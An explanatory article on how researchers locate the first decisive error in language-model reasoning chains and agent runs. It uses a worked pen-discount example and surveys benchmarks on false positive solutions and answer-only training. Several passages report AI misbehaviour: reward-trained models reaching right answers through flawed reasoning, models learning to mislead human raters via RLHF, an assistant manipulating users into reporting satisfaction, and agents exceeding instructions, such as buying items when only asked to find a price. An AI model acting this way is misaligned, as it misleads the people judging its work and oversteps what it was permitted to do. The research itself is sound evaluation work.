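# Finding the first decisive step in a language model's reasoning

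## What counts as the first decisive step

When a problem takes several operations to solve, a large language model usually writes out intermediate work before its final answer. Researchers call this work a reasoning chain, or trace, and divide it into steps so that they can judge each one separately. A step may be a sentence, a paragraph or a numbered line. Agents are language models that use tools to run commands, open web pages and edit files, and then read the results. The full record of an agent's attempt at a task is called an agent run, and each action in it also counts as a step.

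Evaluators can judge an attempt by its outcome or by its process. To judge the outcome, they compare the final answer with a reference answer, which a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) treats as correct, or, for a coding agent, they run tests on the finished program. To judge the process, they check whether each step is correct. Outcome checks take little effort, but they only assess the attempt as a whole. Someone who wants to repair the system or decide whether to trust an argument also needs to know where the reasoning went wrong. Researchers therefore distinguish detection, which is determining that a chain of reasoning contains an error, from localisation, which is identifying the step where the reasoning went wrong.

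Localisation presupposes that there is a right step to name. An invented example shows why that is less simple than it sounds. Four pens cost £3 each, with 25% off the total; what is the change from £20? The pens come to £12, the discount takes off £3, and the change is £11. Suppose a model writes this instead:

| Step | What the model writes | Is it true? | Would correcting this step alone lead to £11? |
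|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four pens at £3 cost £14. | No | No |
| 2 | No, four times three is twelve, so they cost £12. | Yes | Nothing to correct |
| 3 | The 25% comes off one pen, which saves £0.75. | No, it misreads the question | Yes |
| 4 | That leaves £11.25 to pay. | Only if step 3 is | Yes |
| 5 | The change is £8.75. | Only if step 4 is | Yes |

Four notions are easy to confuse here. The first false step is step 1, which contains the first untrue statement. The decisive step is step 3, where the chain lost the right answer. The error becomes visible at step 5, because a shopkeeper who looks only at the last line sees nothing wrong before then. The forking point is where the answers would change if someone had the same model finish the problem a hundred times from each point in the chain. This is probably also step 3, but it need not be.

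### The first false step

Under the simplest rule, the first decisive step is the earliest one that asserts something false. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, looked for this step in 237 numbered solutions that three models had written for 79 hard physics questions. The false claim could be about the question, the physics and mathematics involved, or what the solution itself had said earlier. In the pen chain, the first such step is step 1, even though step 2 corrects the sum and the answer doesn't use the £14.

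The annotators' instructions included a similar boundary case. At step 2, a solution uses a fall height of 2R where the problem gives R, and it uses 2R consistently afterwards. Step 7 contains a separate mistake, which determines the numerical answer. The correct label is step 2. Yeadon and colleagues chose this rule because deciding which error mattered most for the answer requires a second judgement, which they considered less reliable.

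The rule counts false statements as errors and almost nothing else. A missing proof is not an error, nor is a plausible claim without support, unless the claim is false. Exploration is also allowed. If the model had first proposed taking the discount off each pen separately, then gone back to the total because the first method was clumsy, an annotator would have had nothing to mark. But the false statement "four pens at £3 cost £14" is an error even in an approach the model later abandons. The annotators disagreed most about how to treat exploration when they discussed their pilot labels.

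Other evaluators treat repaired mistakes the opposite way. *OPV* (2025), which describes a model for checking long solutions, instructs the checker to count a step as correct if a later step accurately revises it. By that rule, the first error in the pen chain is at step 3. Two careful graders could therefore report different first errors, each correctly applying their own rule.

What counts as the first decisive step depends largely on whether a chain is treated as a list of assertions or as the current state of the model's reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) treats it as a list. Each step scores 1 if it contains no reasoning error and 0 otherwise, and the solution's score is the product, so a single bad step makes the whole solution incorrect. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) adopts the same principle for reasoning that only moves forward. For models that revise what they wrote,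 it instead represents the reasoning so far as a graph, in which each node is a result, arrows connect it to the results it rests on, and later steps can change or delete nodes. Under this approach, the pen chain is wrong after step 1, right after step 2, and wrong again from step 3 onwards.

It is also unclear whether steps 4 and 5 count as mistakes. Their arithmetic is correct (£12 less £0.75 is £11.25, and £20 less £11.25 is £8.75), but they rely on the £0.75, which came from an earlier error. The mathematicians who annotated the benchmark *Hard2Verify* (2025) were told to give no credit for an "error carried forward", so they would mark both steps wrong. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, a step passes if it only restates the position, and fails if it uses the earlier error to work towards an answer, as both steps do here. The label for a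 failed step then records the type of the original error. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoids the choice by cutting off every chain after its first incorrect step. The first false step is the same under all these approaches, but the choice between them affects whether step 4 counts as a mistake, which matters when the question is about causes.

### The decisive step

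For a failed attempt one can ask which error cost the right answer. The usual formulation comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, who studied teams of agents that take turns. Write τ for a run and Z(τ) for its result, where Z(τ) = 1 means that the run failed and Z(τ) = 0 that it succeeded. Take a failed run and pick a step t at which an agent made a mistake. Keep everything before t, replace the action at t with a correct one, and let the later actions adjust. Call the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. If Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0, the mistake at t was a decisive error. Several steps may pass this test, and Zhang and colleagues take the earliest:

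t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

(In the original each candidate is a pair, a step and the agent acting at it, because the aim was also to find out which agent to blame. For a single chain the step is enough.)

In the pens example, correcting step 1 means writing £12 where the model wrote £14. Step 2 then has nothing to repair, but step 3 still takes the discount off only one pen, so the change is still £8.75. Z stays at 1, so step 1 is not decisive. Correcting step 3 means taking a £3 discount off the total. The later steps then give a discounted total of £9 and change of £11. Z becomes 0, so step 3 is decisive.

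But step 4 passes the test too. If someone replaces "£11.25 to pay" with "£9 to pay", step 5 gives £11. Step 5 also passes, since someone could write £11 straight into it. In any chain that ends by stating its answer, replacing the last step with the right answer works, so the definition would be nearly empty without a way to choose among the steps that pass. A grader who doesn't call step 4 a mistake, because its arithmetic is sound, can exclude it for that reason, but other graders need a tie-break.

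Taking the earliest step is a sensible tie-break, since it picks out the misreading rather than the arithmetic that followed from it. Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026) call this a convention in *HPFA*, and *DeFA* (2026) uses a different one. In *DeFA*, a judge model (a language model that assesses another model's reasoning) checks whether each candidate step had a feasible correct alternative and whether that alternative would have prevented the failure. If several steps qualify, it compares how directly each explains the failure. In one example, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent uses the table to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 reports the resulting count. The judge selects step 16, which matches the human label.

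In Zhang and colleagues' definition, later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness" after a step is corrected. Read literally, this means every later mistake is corrected too, so any mistake would count as decisive and the first decisive step would always be the first mistake. The definition makes sense only if later steps follow from the corrected one and any mistakes the correction doesn't prevent still happen. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) uses a similar definition, in which the same agents continue from the corrected state under the same policies, which are their rules for choosing actions. A researcher can do this by restoring the state before a step, changing the step and letting the same model continue, a procedure called replay.

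Replay involves chance, because a language model does not write the same thing every time. A prefix is the question together with all the steps up to a given point. A rollout is one fresh continuation that the model samples from a prefix, through to a final answer. Suppose someone corrects step 1 of the pen chain and lets the model continue. The model now has the right cost of £12, as the original chain did after step 2. Some rollouts from there may well take the discount off the total and reach £11, but so might rollouts from the original chain after step 2, without any correction. A single success after a change therefore proves little. The change helped only if successes are more frequent with it than without it.

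*HPFA*, which covers mathematics, coding and privacy problems, defines the root cause of a failed chain as its "earliest recoverable step", the smallest k for which some replacement of step k, followed by freshly sampled later steps, yields a correct answer. In the pen chain, step 1 can meet this condition, although one would expect the definition to pick out step 3, as before. If step 1 is replaced with "four pens cost £12 before a quarter comes off the lot", the model will probably read the discount correctly when it gets there. Even without that hint, one could keep sampling until a rollout happens to succeed. Either way, step 1 qualifies, although the £14 had nothing to do with the failure. Zhu and colleagues require the replacement to have the same granularity as the original step, and they fix the sampling procedure in advance. These rules make such cases less likely but don't rule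 them out. The definition therefore finds the earliest step from which the chain could have been rescued, which is useful for rescuing it but may not be the step that caused the failure.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) use probability to define the decisive step in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. V(hₜ) is the probability that an agent succeeds if it resumes from the prefix hₜ with its remaining step budget. The drop at step t is V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ), and the decisive step is the one with the largest drop. In a failed run, V starts at the agent's ordinary success rate on the task and ends at zero, so the drops add up to that success rate and each step can be assigned a share of the loss. In the pens example, suppose V is 0.70 through steps 1 and 2, falls to 0.03 at step 3 and reaches 0 by the end. Step 3 then accounts for 0.67 of the 0.70, or about 96%.

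This definition doesn't require anyone to find a mistake at the step, so a run can have a decisive step without containing a false statement. In one software task that Shen and colleagues examined closely, the agent's chances fell from 9 successes in 32 continuations to none in 32 at step 6. At that step the agent had only run a search command, which is neither true nor false, but the search turned it towards the wrong class (a unit of program code).

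Sometimes correcting a single step is not enough to make a failed run succeed. For example, if an agent must deliver two files and gets each wrong for an unrelated reason, the run still fails when only one mistake is corrected. *FALAT* (2026) generalises the definition to cover such cases. It looks for a decisive step set, which is a minimal set of steps whose joint correction would recover the expected output. An ordinary decisive step is a set with one member. Researchers disagree about how often real failures have a single decisive step.

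### Where the error becomes visible

Engineers of dependable systems have long distinguished between a fault (a candidate cause), an error (a deviation in the system's state) and a failure (the system not delivering what it was supposed to). *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies these distinctions to 95 failed runs, 88 of them from the collection that Zhang and colleagues had labelled by hand. It looks for the origin, the earliest deviation in the system's state that led to the failure. In those 88 runs, the origin came at a median of 18% of the way through, and the visible symptom followed after a further 67% of the run.

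The origin matched the human label for the decisive step in 40 of the 88 runs. It came earlier in 37, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the labelled step acted on it. Correcting the plan should often have worked too, which would make the plan the decisive step under the formal definition. In the other 11 runs the origin came later, and in most of these the human annotators had marked a real error that the agents later repaired, as in the £14 example. The counts are rough because a language model did the reading for this comparison and no human checked its consistency.

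The first visible sign of trouble can come many steps after the decisive error. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had human annotators, working from a language model's drafts, mark the decisive error, the point beyond recovery and the first visible sign in 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. Half the runs had made the decisive error by step 7, and half were beyond recovery by about step 12. Among runs that showed any sign of trouble, the median first sign came at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. In one run, the agent tries at step 2 to move into the folder that holds a code repository, and the command fails without printing anything. The agent takes the lack of output to mean the command worked and builds an entire website in the wrong place. The first error message appears at step 23, when the version-control program reports that the folder is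 not a repository.

"Beyond recovery" here means only that no recovery followed, because the annotators judged finished runs without replaying them. Shen and colleagues define a point of no return statistically, as the earliest step from which a 95% upper confidence bound on V stays at or below 0.15. On their main set of coding runs, this point came a median of six steps after the decisive step.

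Where a reader notices the error also depends on what they check the reasoning against. In the pen problem, a reader who has only the reference answer notices it at step 5, one who expects a quarter to come off £12 notices it at the £11.25 in step 4, and one who rereads the question notices it at step 3. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) formalises this for a checker that reads a chain in order. Let Iᵢ = 1 if the question and the earlier steps support step i, and let Oᵢ = 1 if step i gives a valid basis for the next step. A checker that compares each step only with what came before rejects the first step with Iᵢ = 0. But a faulty step can look well supported (Iᵢ = 1), with the fault visible only when the next step builds on it (Oᵢ = 0). The checker may then first reject a step later than the one that introduced the error.

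Confusing the two moments is a real risk, and at least one diagnosis method errs mostly by choosing a step that is too late. When *TrajAudit* (2026), which works on coding agents, chose the wrong step, it was later than the human label in 81% of cases. The average delay was 14.5 steps.

### Forking points

A forking point is a place in a chain where the distribution of final answers over many rollouts changes sharply, regardless of which answers are correct. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* for single tokens, the words or fragments of words that a model writes one at a time. Their simplest illustration is a question about the current British head of state. The model names Queen Elizabeth if it has written that the year is 2021, and King Charles if it has written 2024. In a trivia question they tested, the correct answer,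 Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until the 34th token, where the distribution collapsed onto a wrong answer, Mia Sara.

That fork looks like the start of an error, but others do not. The same study found forks at punctuation marks, which can't be true or false, and at the choice between "that" and "who".

Because rollouts vary, some apparent forks are only sampling noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) found that with hundreds of rollouts at each position, the answer distribution changes smoothly almost everywhere and sharply at the forks. They measure a change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of answer shares, and count a fork where the distance between neighbouring positions exceeds a threshold such as 0.10. Suppose that after step 2 of the pen chain 70% of rollouts end in £11, 20% in £8.75 and 10%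 in something else, and that after step 3 the shares are 3%, 95% and 2%. The distance is half of (0.67 + 0.75 + 0.08), or 0.75, which is far above the threshold and so counts as a fork.

In that case the fork falls on the decisive step. Now suppose the model misreads discounts of this kind every time. Nearly all rollouts end in £8.75 from the start, so nothing changes at step 3 and there is no fork. Writing the right discount into step 3 would still correct the answer, so step 3 is still decisive by the definition of Zhang and colleagues. There is no decisive step to locate by the definition of Shen and colleagues, who class a task as doomed from the start if the agent succeeds on it at most one time in eight. The definitions give different results when a model's error is systematic, which may be when a developer most wants to find it.

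### When the answer is right

Only a failed attempt can have a decisive step, because the definition starts from Z(τ) = 1. Suppose the model had taken "25% off the total" to mean that one pen in every four is free. This misreading would give a wrong answer for five pens, but for four it leaves £9 to pay and £11 in change, which matches the reference. Evaluators call the four-pen solution a false positive solution because its final answer is right but its reasoning is unsound. The misreading is the attempt's first false step, but the attempt has no decisive step because there is no failure for a correction to undo.

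The case is less clear when a model writes £14, corrects it to £12 and then handles the discount correctly. Its chain also has a first false step and no decisive one, but whether the reasoning counts as unsound depends on the rule for repaired mistakes. Agents often make such repairs. In the collection that Zhao and colleagues annotated, 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error.

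## Why a correct or convincing answer does not show sound reasoning

A misreading that happens to give the right change for four pens will pass a check of the final answer, and a chain can also pass without a valid argument in other ways. Two errors can cancel. For example, a model might take £4 off the £12, which leaves £8, and then wrongly subtract £8 from £20 to get £11, the correct change. A chain can also contain a false claim that the answer doesn't depend on. Or the model can guess the answer, or remember it from training, and state it after steps that don't support it. A reader then sees only a jump from the steps to the answer, and the text seldom shows whether the model guessed or remembered.

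### Types of false positive solution

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted false positive solutions by how each one reached the answer. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by rewarding only correct final answers, and collected four of its solutions to each of 170 competition problems. A judge model drafted the categories. Four annotators with advanced training in mathematics then reviewed the solutions, and the team revised the categories to fit the annotators' findings.

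| Type | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | 34 | The model divides by x without checking that x is not zero. The solution is x = 2, so no harm is done. |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | It simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, and gets 1/4. |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | 21 | It tests n = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that n² + n is always even. |
| Miracle step | 21 | After some confused steps it writes x = 1003, which is right, with no justification. |
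| Unverified assumption | 18 | It assumes that a triangle is equilateral. The largest area does occur in that case. |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | It finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value. |

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. Adding one line would fix many of the solutions that neglect a precondition, but no addition would make crossing out digits a valid method. A single solution can also contain several flaws. In one, the model tries two pairs of functions that don't satisfy an equation, then writes down the correct pair without deriving it. It checks that pair only for n = 1 and declares it the only solution. It also makes an algebra error that doesn't affect the answer.

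A flawed solution can reach the right answer through a coincidence that is hard to spot. In one problem, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2, and reflects it in the y-axis. The task is to find the starting point from the point reached after six rounds. The model counted each of the three operations as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. But two rounds return any point to where it started, so undoing two gives the same result as undoing six. The answer was right only because of this pattern, which appears nowhere in the solution.

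To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without written reasoning and collected 64 high-probability answers to each problem. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems with miracle steps and 63% for those with other types of false positive. On the AIME 2024 benchmark, answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. The model evidently had some access to the answer before it wrote any steps. Mang and colleagues think it had memorised many of the answers, but they didn't vary its training data, so a good sense of which answers are plausible could explain part of the result.

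Giving a model the right answer doesn't reliably improve its reasoning. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four models the right answers in advance and scored the models' written reasoning with automatic measures of quality. The scores improved consistently on only one of four sets of problems.

### How often it happens

Researchers began to count these cases when they graded steps as well as answers. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues tested models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. For each model, annotators looked for incorrect steps in 200 solutions with correct answers. The best earlier method had errors in 14.0% of such solutions, and the researchers' own best method reduced this to 3.4%. One flawed solution was to a problem about how many face masks a man uses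 every two days if he uses six a day. The model writes that "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplies six by two and gets the correct answer, 12.

School problems turned out to be the easy case. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected solutions by twelve open models to problems at several levels of difficulty. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics marked the earliest error in each solution. A label counted only if three annotators agreed on it, and Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three out of five did. Among the solutions with right answers, they found:

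| Problem set | Level | Right answers | With an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The annotators could count a missing justification as an error, so these rates are higher than they would be if only false statements counted. The pattern also appears outside this collection. In a separate check by Mang and colleagues, annotators rejected the reasoning in 44 of 316 MATH solutions with correct answers (14%) and 124 of 236 such solutions from OlympiadBench (53%).

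Arithmetic explains part of the trend. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by luck or memory on 2% of problems, whatever their difficulty. If it also solves 90% of them soundly, false positives make up 2 of every 92 right answers, or about 2%. If it solves only 5% soundly, they make up 2 of every 7, or 29%. So the false-positive rate depends on the model and the problems, and a better model should have a lower rate on the same problems.

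Better models still produce false positives. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems that their small model had answered correctly at least once, but never with sound reasoning, and gave them to four leading models of 2025. Annotators found false positives in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are high partly because of how the team chose the problems, and o4-mini's solutions were so terse that the annotators sometimes had little to assess.

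Benchmarks have also become harder as models have improved, and *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports more shortcuts on harder benchmarks. It defines a shortcut as a solution that reaches the right answer by search, guessing or recall at the step the problem was meant to test. The share of shortcuts was 2.2% on common mathematics problems, 28.3% on Olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Across frontier models, between 8.2% and 44.1% of right answers relied on a shortcut. For GPT-5.5 the figure was 21.0%, so its accuracy falls from 48.1% to 38.0% if shortcuts earn no credit.

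The typical shortcut varies by subject. In physics, 66% of shortcuts were formulas that the model proposed and fitted to the problem instead of deriving. In chemistry, 60% were candidate answers, often remembered ones, that the model checked against the data without ruling out alternatives.

Judge models produced the rates for individual frontier models, and Ren and colleagues compared the judges with experts on 300 solutions. They describe the rates as lower bounds because the judges found only 61% of the shortcuts that the experts had marked. But the judges also flagged solutions that the experts had passed. The experts marked 35.2% of the solutions and the judges flagged 32.4%, which, combined with the 61%, means that about a third of the flags were false alarms. On a set with few real shortcuts, false alarms could outnumber missed shortcuts, so the true rates could be higher or lower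 than reported.

A shortcut can also be a valid argument. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, listed the primes near it, and multiplied runs of six until one product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves that the answer is right. A search for the first false step would find nothing, because the objection is to the choice of method.

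How often a right answer comes with unreliable reasoning also depends on the form of the answer. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, checked by hand 20 right-answer solutions from each of three benchmarks, all by the same model. Two of the benchmarks were different years of AIME problems, which ask for a number, and there they found unreliable reasoning in four solutions for one year and one for the other. They found it in ten for GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test on which a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The samples are small, but a judge model gave similar rates over the full sets (15.5%, 10.9% and 45.7%, in the same order).

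### When training rewards only the answer

Many developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program rewards those with the right final answer, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. A false positive, which reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning, gets the same reward as a sound solution.

The calculation is easy to follow in group relative policy optimisation, the method that Ding and colleagues used. The update strengthens or weakens each solution according to its advantage:

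A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the solution's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the rewards for all solutions to the same problem. Suppose a model writes eight solutions, of which four are sound, two reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and two reach a wrong answer. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers −1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. All six solutions with right answers have an advantage of +0.58, so the update strengthens the flawed ones as much as the sound ones.

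Ding and colleagues instead deduct 1 from the reward when a checking model finds a flaw in a solution with the right answer. In the example, the two flawed solutions now earn 0. The mean reward falls to 0.25 and the flawed solutions' advantage becomes −0.30, so the update makes the model less likely to produce them.

Without such a penalty, training doesn't seem to remove the flaws. Ding and colleagues tested three models before training, and a judge model found flaws in 20% to 40% of their right-answer solutions. When they trained a model on answers alone, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of right-answer solutions with flaws stayed near 30%. If flawed solutions had reached the right answer only as often as before while sound solutions became more common, that share should have fallen. The steady share suggests that the model got better at reaching right answers through both sound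 and flawed reasoning.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues saw signs that a model can reach right answers through flawed reasoning. They trained one version of a model to imitate solutions written by people and another by rewarding right answers. The two gave wrong answers about equally often (22.3% and 23.5%), but the reasoning was flawed in 11.4% of the first version's right answers and 19.8% of the second's. The size of this difference is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough.

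Uesato and colleagues also found that training on final answers alone can reduce flawed reasoning. They trained a reward model, which scores solutions, to predict after each step whether the final answer would be right. Although it learned only from final answers, its predictions agreed with human labels of the steps more often (85%) than with the answer-based labels it had trained on (77%). They suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When they used its scores as the reward, the rate of flawed reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that these results may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In other fields a bad method can produce the desired result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

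Rewarding sound reasoning directly also has mixed effects. Mang and colleagues had a model score each solution against a marking scheme written for that problem, and used the score as the reward. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, but slips that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions became longer and more detailed. These counts come from a judge model and are probably too high, because in the comparison with human annotators, the annotators had accepted about a quarter of the solutions it flagged. However, the judge treated the two training methods similarly.

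Ding and colleagues found that penalising flawed solutions from the start slowed early progress, since a weak model has few sound solutions to learn from. They also tried rewarding the share of steps that came before the first error. The model then wrote only the steps it was confident about and left out the rest, which produced more of the jumps the reward was meant to prevent.

### Answers that only sound right

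When a task has no reference answer, people often have to judge the reasoning by reading it. This is true of proofs, where the argument is itself the answer. Expert graders for *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level mathematics, found that "near-miss" proofs were common. These look like graduate-level reasoning but fail at precise logical implications, so a hurried reader could easily accept them.

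Checking the final answer filters out only some solutions with unsound reasoning. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) rates proofs on qualities other than correctness, such as simplicity. Limiting the comparison to solutions with right answers had only part of the effect of limiting it to fully correct ones. Gemini 3 Flash gained most when only the answer was checked, because this let in solutions that reached the right answer without justifying it, and these made the model look better than its complete proofs did.

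Medical explanations carry a similar risk, although there is less evidence. *Artificial Intelligence Clinical Reasoning in Board-Style Clinical Vignettes* tested four chatbots on ten written cases, and several gave persuasive explanations for wrong diagnoses. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* describes the opposite, a case in which flawed medical reasoning led to the right answer. Neither paper shows how often these mismatches occur in medicine as a whole. *Medical reasoning in LLMs* reports a more favourable result, with few mistakes in DeepSeek R1's reasoning. The model's longer outputs were more often wrong, so length did not indicate more careful reasoning.

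Experts can be misled as well. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, experts rated models' explanations of radiology reports for patients. They disagreed about one explanation of a trauma report until an audit showed that it omitted a finding important for safety, and then they all rated it inaccurate. The study attributes the initial disagreement to the fluency of the text. That is plausible, but the experts never saw the same omission in a less fluent text, and they might have missed it there too.

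Training can make this worse when people's approval is the reward. If raters approve of a wrong answer because it sounds right, the update strengthens whatever made it sound right. Mang and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, as evidence that reinforcement learning can amplify a model's tendency to invent plausible justifications. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings determine the reward.)

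### When checking the answer is enough

Checking answers is still worthwhile. A program can compare two numbers with almost no computation, whereas Zheng and colleagues needed three to five highly trained annotators for each solution and still discarded nearly a third of them. Judgements about answers are also easier to reproduce. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), people and several models assessed the same reasoning chains and agreed on whether the answer was right, but not on the reason for a failure.

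A right answer is still evidence of sound reasoning, especially on easy problems. In the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, 96.5% of the solutions with right answers contained no error. Many of the errors that do occur are harmless. In one collection of 24 flawed reasoning chains with right answers, only two had a flaw in the argument that supported the answer.

Uesato and colleagues sensibly suggest judging by outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of the outcome exists. For example, engineers can measure a chip layout's area and power consumption without knowing how the designer arrived at the layout. Anyone can likewise check the six primes by multiplying them. These checks establish that the result is good, so the reasoning adds little for someone who only wants the result.

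A match with a reference answer shows only that this answer to this question is right. That is enough for someone who just needs the change from £20 for four pens, but not for someone who will use the same method for five pens, teach it to a student, or train another model on it. It is also not enough when a benchmark score is meant to measure reasoning ability. When Ren and colleagues told a model to avoid shortcuts and to abstain if it had no valid derivation, its accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 50.6% to 37.3%. The share of problems it answered correctly without shortcuts fell much less, from 41.2% to 35.2%.

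Checking only the answer can also penalize good reasoning. In *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may derive a result correctly and then copy the wrong option from a multiple-choice list. An answer check scores this reasoning the same as reasoning that was wrong throughout, although only the last line is wrong.

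In everyday use there is usually no reference answer, so the user has to decide whether to trust the model. Sound reasoning helps here even if the user cares only about the answer. Uesato and colleagues let their models decline the 30% of questions on which a reward model had the least confidence in the solution. This cut the rate of wrong answers by about four-fifths for the model that had learned from human solutions, and by about two-thirds for the model trained only on final answers. One possible reason is that a reward model can use the steps to judge an answer only if right answers usually come with correct steps.

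## When the error lies in how the task was read

Step 3 of the pen chain takes the 25% off one pen, although the question applies it to the total. The arithmetic in steps 3 to 5 is correct, so someone who checks only whether each line follows from the lines before it will find no fault. Checking the answer by addition won't reveal the error either, because £8.75 and £11.25 make £20. Asking the model again may not help if it reads the discount this way every time.

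A misreading is hard to notice because it conflicts only with the question, whereas a slip in arithmetic conflicts with the numbers around it. A checker who accepts the chain's version of the question therefore has no way to detect the error. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes how an agent might misunderstand an instruction at its first step and build the wrong thing, and how this might go unnoticed until the agent falls into an infinite loop.

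Some misreadings are easy to catch, though. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to insert one error into each of 1,800 correct solutions to word problems, then tested whether models detected the errors. GPT-4 detected 98.6% of the errors in which a value no longer matched the question, but only 68.1% of the calculation errors. A wrong number is easy to spot when the question is short and the checker rereads it. The error in step 3 of the pen chain is probably harder to catch, because the 25% and the £3 both come from the question and only the connection between them is wrong.

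### Ways to misread a task

| Misreading | Example with the pens |
|---|---|
| Dropping or altering a condition | The model ignores the discount, or takes it off one pen. |
| Silently filling in an assumption | It adds a sales tax that the question doesn't mention. |
| Substituting an easier question | It works out the discounted price, £9, and stops there. |
| Taking an instruction to permit more than it did | An agent asked to find out the price buys the pens. |

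When a model drops a condition from the task, there may be no separate step to mark as the error. Suppose a problem includes a discount, and the model's whole chain is "Four pens cost £12. The change is £8." The first sentence is true, but the step that should have come next, applying the discount, is missing. The annotator therefore has to label the second sentence, because it is the first one that needed the discount.

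An unstated assumption can look like ordinary cooperation with the user. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents that use tools, includes a labelled run in which the agent accepts a user's claim without calling the tool that could have verified it. The agent says nothing false about the conversation, since the user did make the claim, but it wrongly treats the claim as established.

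When a model answers a different question from the one it was given, its work on that question may be entirely correct. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) gives the example of a model that computes an area instead of the requested perimeter.

An agent that exceeds its instructions may understand the goal and misjudge only what it is allowed to do to reach it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases of agents reading routine instructions as permission to do more than was intended. This kind of misreading is hard to check against the text of a task, because people seldom write down everything they don't want an agent to do.

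### How often errors begin here

Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) give the most detailed count for mathematics in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*. They took 583 MATH benchmark problems that the open model Llama-3.3-70B got wrong and classified its errors by hand. They found 230 errors of logic, 185 of understanding the problem, 135 of arithmetic or algebra, and smaller numbers of other types. Some solutions contained more than one type.

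Of the 185 errors of understanding, 69 were misread figures, tables or charts. These are a special case because the model cannot see images and has to work out a drawing from the code that produces it. In another 53 cases the model ignored a condition, in 31 it added one that the problem didn't state, and in 27 it misinterpreted one. The last five concerned ranges, quantities and comparisons. Excluding the misread figures, tables and charts, there were 116 misreadings of the text, about one for every five failed problems.

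The share of errors counted as misreadings depends on how a taxonomy defines its categories. Yoshida and colleagues put 12 cases of faulty reasoning about the problem's conditions under logic, but another annotator might have called them misreadings. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) separates misreading the question from "modeling error", in which the model sets up the wrong equation. Step 3 of the pen chain could be either, because a model that interpreted "off the total" correctly might still have written 25% of £3. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) uses a broader category, false premises, which includes misunderstood concepts and units as well as errors drawn from the problem description. Percentages from different taxonomies are therefore not directly comparable.

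These taxonomies also don't always label the first error. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, a judge model gives each wrong response one label for its most critical mistake, which may not be its first. Yoshida and colleagues counted errors wherever they occurred. Misreadings probably come first more often than other errors, since a model has to interpret a problem before calculating, but the counts don't establish this.

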